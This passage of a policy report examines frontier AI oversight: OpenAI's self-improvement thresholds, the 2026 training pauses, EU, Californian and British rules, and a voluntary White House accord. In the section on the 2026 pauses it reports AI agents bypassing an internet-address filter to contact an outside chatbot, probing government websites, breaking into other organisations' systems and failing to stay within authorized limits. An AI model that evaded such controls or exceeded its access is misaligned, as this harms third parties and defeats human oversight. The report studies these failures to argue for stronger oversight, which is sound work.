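The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of self-improvement capability. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

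OpenAI promised stronger security for models at the High capability level. It promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also kept the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. Anthropic's revised rule about pausing is similar, so both companies' restraint depends partly on what their competitors do.

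Each OpenAI researcher already manages an amount of agent work per day that looks like the output of at least one assistant, although hours of work don't show how capable the assistant is. The Critical threshold is much further away. The formula for human review in the previous section implies that research can't become five times as fast if people keep more than a fifth of the work, however fast the AI is. If the AI works at ten times human speed, people can keep only about 11%, even if they spend no time checking its work. OpenAI therefore wouldn't have to halt until people had given up most of the work, when they might be least able to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so these definitions may not last.

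### The pauses of 2026

People interrupted training several times in 2026. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on its unreleased model Astra wherever that work didn't meet strengthened controls. On 18 August, the company announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning it used to prepare its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned run stayed on hold until the company restarted it on 28 August.

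Anthropic also paused some of its training after finding that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during badly configured security tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The broadest pause came in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed a filter on internet addresses on 20 September and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then suspended other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. It set no date for resuming, but would do so once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed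 American government websites. Later that month, Reuters cited a report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits in tests.

These cases show that a company can still stop its most important training, even at considerable cost. But the September pause followed an escape that a control was supposed to prevent, and Anthropic's pause followed real break-ins. The companies also decided for themselves what to stop and when it was safe to resume. An outside evaluator with access to the same records could at least have told the public whether the new safeguards worked.

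### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or decide who gets credit. Their makers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, notice when something goes wrong, ignore or reverse an output, and stop the system. The person must also know that people tend to trust machines too much. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

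These duties concern systems in use. A company could train a hiring program without human feedback and still comply, as long as the employer's staff could oversee the program. A July 2026 change to the law postponed the duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery.

Other parts of the Act apply more directly to training. Since August 2025, companies that put the most capable general-purpose models on the European market have had to test them, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce large-scale risks, including risks that arise during development. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's directors warned in their November letter that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of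 them. A model used only to build other models could therefore do its most important work before most of these duties apply.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. They must also send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law makes some voluntary promises legally binding, although a company can still revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. As signed in 2025, it required developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but didn't require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

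Securities law also prompted disclosure. An American company that sells shares to the public is liable to investors for false or misleading statements about important matters in its registration documents. Anthropic therefore had a legal reason to describe its research threshold accurately in November, whatever its own safety policy required. Because this duty exists to protect investors, it required Anthropic to disclose the risk but not to stop taking it.

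### Promises without penalties

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. In the same week, he promised never to "stifle" AI.

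An auditor could still be useful, depending on what the company must show them and what they are allowed to publish. If a company could redact an audit as heavily as Anthropic redacted METR's report, the public would have to take the auditor's word.

Britain is also relying on voluntary measures. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said the institute wanted to contribute to industry standards and was "not seeking to mandate requirements". By the end of November, the institute was promising drafts within weeks on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research and managing risk.

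Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that people must always keep control of AI systems. He wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" while Britain leads it in 2027. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* lists his four principles: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should be able to check how those risks are managed, and AI should serve the public good.

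These principles don't yet specify who would check a company or what would happen if it failed. The leaders' summit is in November 2027, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham acknowledged the world couldn't wait that long to act. Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would be binding, with penalties for essential services and data centres that don't report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it covers cyberattacks, not how companies train models. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making openness a condition of doing business there. That would give AISI's standards some force, but a company might withhold its models from Britain instead.
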